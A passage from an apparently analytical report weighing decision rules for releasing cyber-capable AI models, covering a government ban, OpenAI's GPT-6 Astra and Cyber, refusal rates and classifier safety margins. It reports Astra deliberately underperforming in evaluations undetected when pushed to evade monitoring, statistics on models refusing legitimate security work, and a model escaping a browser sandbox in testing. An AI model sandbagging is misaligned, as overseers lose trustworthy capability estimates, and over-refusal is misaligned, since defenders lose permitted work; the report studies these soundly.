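These cases concern Mythos models before the order, so they don't measure what defenders lost in those 18 days. The loss was probably modest, because few organisations had Mythos 5, older models were still available, and Fable 5 already refused a great deal of security work. The letter describes Fable's protections as so aggressive that security specialists joked about them. If the safeguards blocked most of what attackers wanted, they must also have blocked much of what defenders wanted. The shutdown probably harmed programmers who used Fable 5 to write and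 repair ordinary code more than it harmed defenders. A longer ban would have been much worse, especially once attackers had found a substitute.

The strong precautionary principle seems to fit the order better than the other rules in this report. The department acted on a possible harm, put the burden of proof on the developer, and lifted the restrictions after deciding that appropriate safeguards were in place. A regulator following maximin would probably have kept the ban, since no safeguard could rule out the worst case. Expected value could also have justified the order if officials thought a hostile intelligence service was likely to gain a great deal from the models, but the department published no such estimate.

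Anthropic's main objection was a version of the paralysis argument. No developer can make a model immune to every jailbreak, so the company argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". This is persuasive if any jailbreak justifies a ban, but it would be weaker if the standard took into account how much the jailbreak added to what attackers could already do.

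The government did not have to meet a similar burden for its own order. The Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published a letter asking whether the department had followed the consultation process legally required for controls on emerging technology. According to S&P Global (2026), Undersecretary Jeffrey Kessler told a congressional committee that other agencies had not conducted a review and did not need to. Nobody outside the department could therefore check whether officials had considered the harm to defenders.

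Politics may explain the order better than any decision rule. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Swire thinks officials used export controls because they wanted to block everyone, including Americans. If he is right, the government's stated reason is poor evidence of how it weighed the danger.

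### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI faced a similar decision two months later. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, it said it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, which is above "High". OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring for dangerous actions whenever Astra was used as an agent.

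By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. In one expert assessment, the model prepared a file and attacked a well-protected browser that opened it. The model escaped the browser's sandbox, which is supposed to isolate web pages from the rest of the computer, and ran commands on the machine.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public two days later, after deciding that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". The model refuses a wider range of security requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky. OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities, and planned to give access next to approved defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue.

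OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without the monitors noticing. OpenAI says it has seen this mainly when it instructs the model to evade monitoring. Still, a reassuring result on a capability test is less informative if the model can hide its abilities, so a developer would need a wider range of estimates.

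On 5 November OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security research. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* presents the model as a tool for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that it wrote working exploits for 948 of the 1,724 Linux flaws it reproduced. GPT-5.6 Sol had managed 166 with the same supporting software. GPT-6 Cyber also found 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla classed as high severity, and Mozilla began releasing fixes soon after receiving the reports. OpenAI first offered the model to selected customers in Daybreak Red, its programme for specialised security work, and planned to extend it to the programme's other customers.

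OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains that the company offers this kind of access because it expects attackers to use AI at a much larger scale and wants trusted defenders to have the best tools first. In the release example, this means trying to prepare for state C, in which attackers have a substitute and most defenders don't.

A developer using maximin and considering only states A and B would have withheld Astra, and so would one who required proof that no harm could occur. OpenAI's wording is closer to choosing the best option above a fixed floor, the approach that led to staged release when the floor was −50. But OpenAI has not published a figure for how much remaining risk is acceptable, so outsiders can't tell whether it set the floor before deciding to release the model or adjusted it afterwards.

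OpenAI and Anthropic have been more pessimistic in classifying models than in deciding whether to release them. When they were unsure whether a model had reached a threshold, they acted as if it had. They then released the model once they judged the safeguards good enough, a judgement about likely harm rather than the worst possible harm.

### Refusals and restricted access

OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend". According to Fried, the company accepted that the safeguards would prevent some legitimate work by businesses and agencies trying to fix weaknesses. The checks can also interrupt long tasks unrelated to security.

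Researchers had already complained of "persistent refusals" from an earlier OpenAI security model. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* gives the company's figures for how often its models completed a set of security requests:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
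| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

OpenAI recommends Daybreak Blue to most defenders, for tasks such as finding flaws and checking patches. The requests in this set probably lean towards riskier work, such as building exploits, because Blue would be nearly useless if they were typical of what most defenders do. Judging by the figures, a defender who needs that riskier work done gains little from the first level of approval and a great deal from the second.

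Eligibility rules exclude some defenders altogether. The terms of OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber allowed approved organisations to use it only internally, not in services for their customers. That is a serious limit for the many small organisations that pay an outside company to protect them. OpenAI has since let approved security companies build its models into their products, which should help. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that high usage costs and changing access rules make it nearly impossible for small and medium-sized companies to use the most advanced American models consistently. It also quotes experts who say companies can prepare for AI-driven attacks without those models.

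Some of the people complaining have commercial interests. Signatories of the letter about Fable 5 included representatives of Adobe, NVIDIA and Zoom, and security companies can sell more with better models. OpenAI's figures also advertise its most specialised service. The complaints may still be right, but a refusal that delays a paying customer's work may do little harm to the public.

Fable 5's refusals are partly deliberate. Anthropic sets the model's classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. The company calls this a "safety margin" and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

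Kaivanto's method for setting a threshold shows how much such a margin can cost. Suppose harmless requests average 0 on a classifier's scale and harmful ones average 3, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. One security request in 1,000 from the public is harmful, compared with one in a million from verified defenders. These figures are invented. The thresholds that keep the expected cost of mistakes lowest give these results:

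| Users | Cost of missing one harmful request, in blocked harmless requests | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 1,000 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Public | 100,000 | 51% | 0.12% |
| Verified defenders | 100,000 | 1.2% | 23% |

When missing a harmful request becomes 100 times as bad, the developer blocks about half of the public's harmless requests instead of one in 15. Verified defenders avoid most of that blocking. Their filter misses a much larger share of harmful requests, but they make so few that only about 0.2 per million get through, compared with 1.2 per million from the public.

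This is a good argument for giving different users different access, provided that verification works. If criminals steal defenders' accounts, a larger share of requests from verified accounts will be harmful, and the looser filter becomes dangerous. The argument also supports making verification quick and easy, because honest defenders who don't complete it face the stricter filter.

A developer that maximizes expected value will leave a large safety margin if misses are harmful enough, so a large margin does not show that a developer is averse to ambiguity. Suppose a developer thinks the harm from a miss could be anywhere from 1,000 to 100,000 units and uses the top figure, but counts each blocked request only as an annoyance. It is then being pessimistic only about attackers, which ambiguity aversion alone does not justify.

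### What the written frameworks require

Developers' frameworks handle inconclusive tests differently. Anthropic's 2025 policy, since revised, put the burden of proof on the developer. OpenAI's framework defines danger levels by what a model can do, but the company has sometimes acted before it could establish that a model met the definition of a level, as with ChatGPT Agent and with Astra in August.

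In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind deals with the problem by setting alert thresholds, which are meant to warn when a model might reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. The thresholds help with abilities that improve gradually, but would help less with a sudden jump like the one in the Zero Energy tests.

The safety chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, cites the precautionary principle. Developers sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must decide whether each serious risk is acceptable, using a safety margin that allows for abilities that improve after testing, tests that fail to bring out what a model can do, and safeguards that people get around.

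The code's margin applies to the decision whether to release a model, whereas Anthropic's applies to individual requests after release. The code's margin is similar to the one a developer adds by widening a range of estimates to cover model uncertainty. The code doesn't specify how wide the margin should be, so two signatories with the same test results could reach opposite decisions.

These rules take much less account of benefits to defenders. The capability thresholds describe harm, so a developer can stay below one by removing an ability that defenders rely on. Security specialists told Axios in June that companies might do this if they feared government punishment. The EU code does list the balance between offence and defence among the factors that can affect a risk, so a signatory can count defenders' gains there. OpenAI and Anthropic consider defenders mainly through their access programmes,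 after deciding how dangerous a model is.

Since the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic has been working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to rate jailbreaks. It proposes scoring each jailbreak on how much uplift it gives a user over existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack still requires, and how easily others could discover it. If Anthropic's tests were accurate, the jailbreak that led to the June order would have scored very low on the first criterion.
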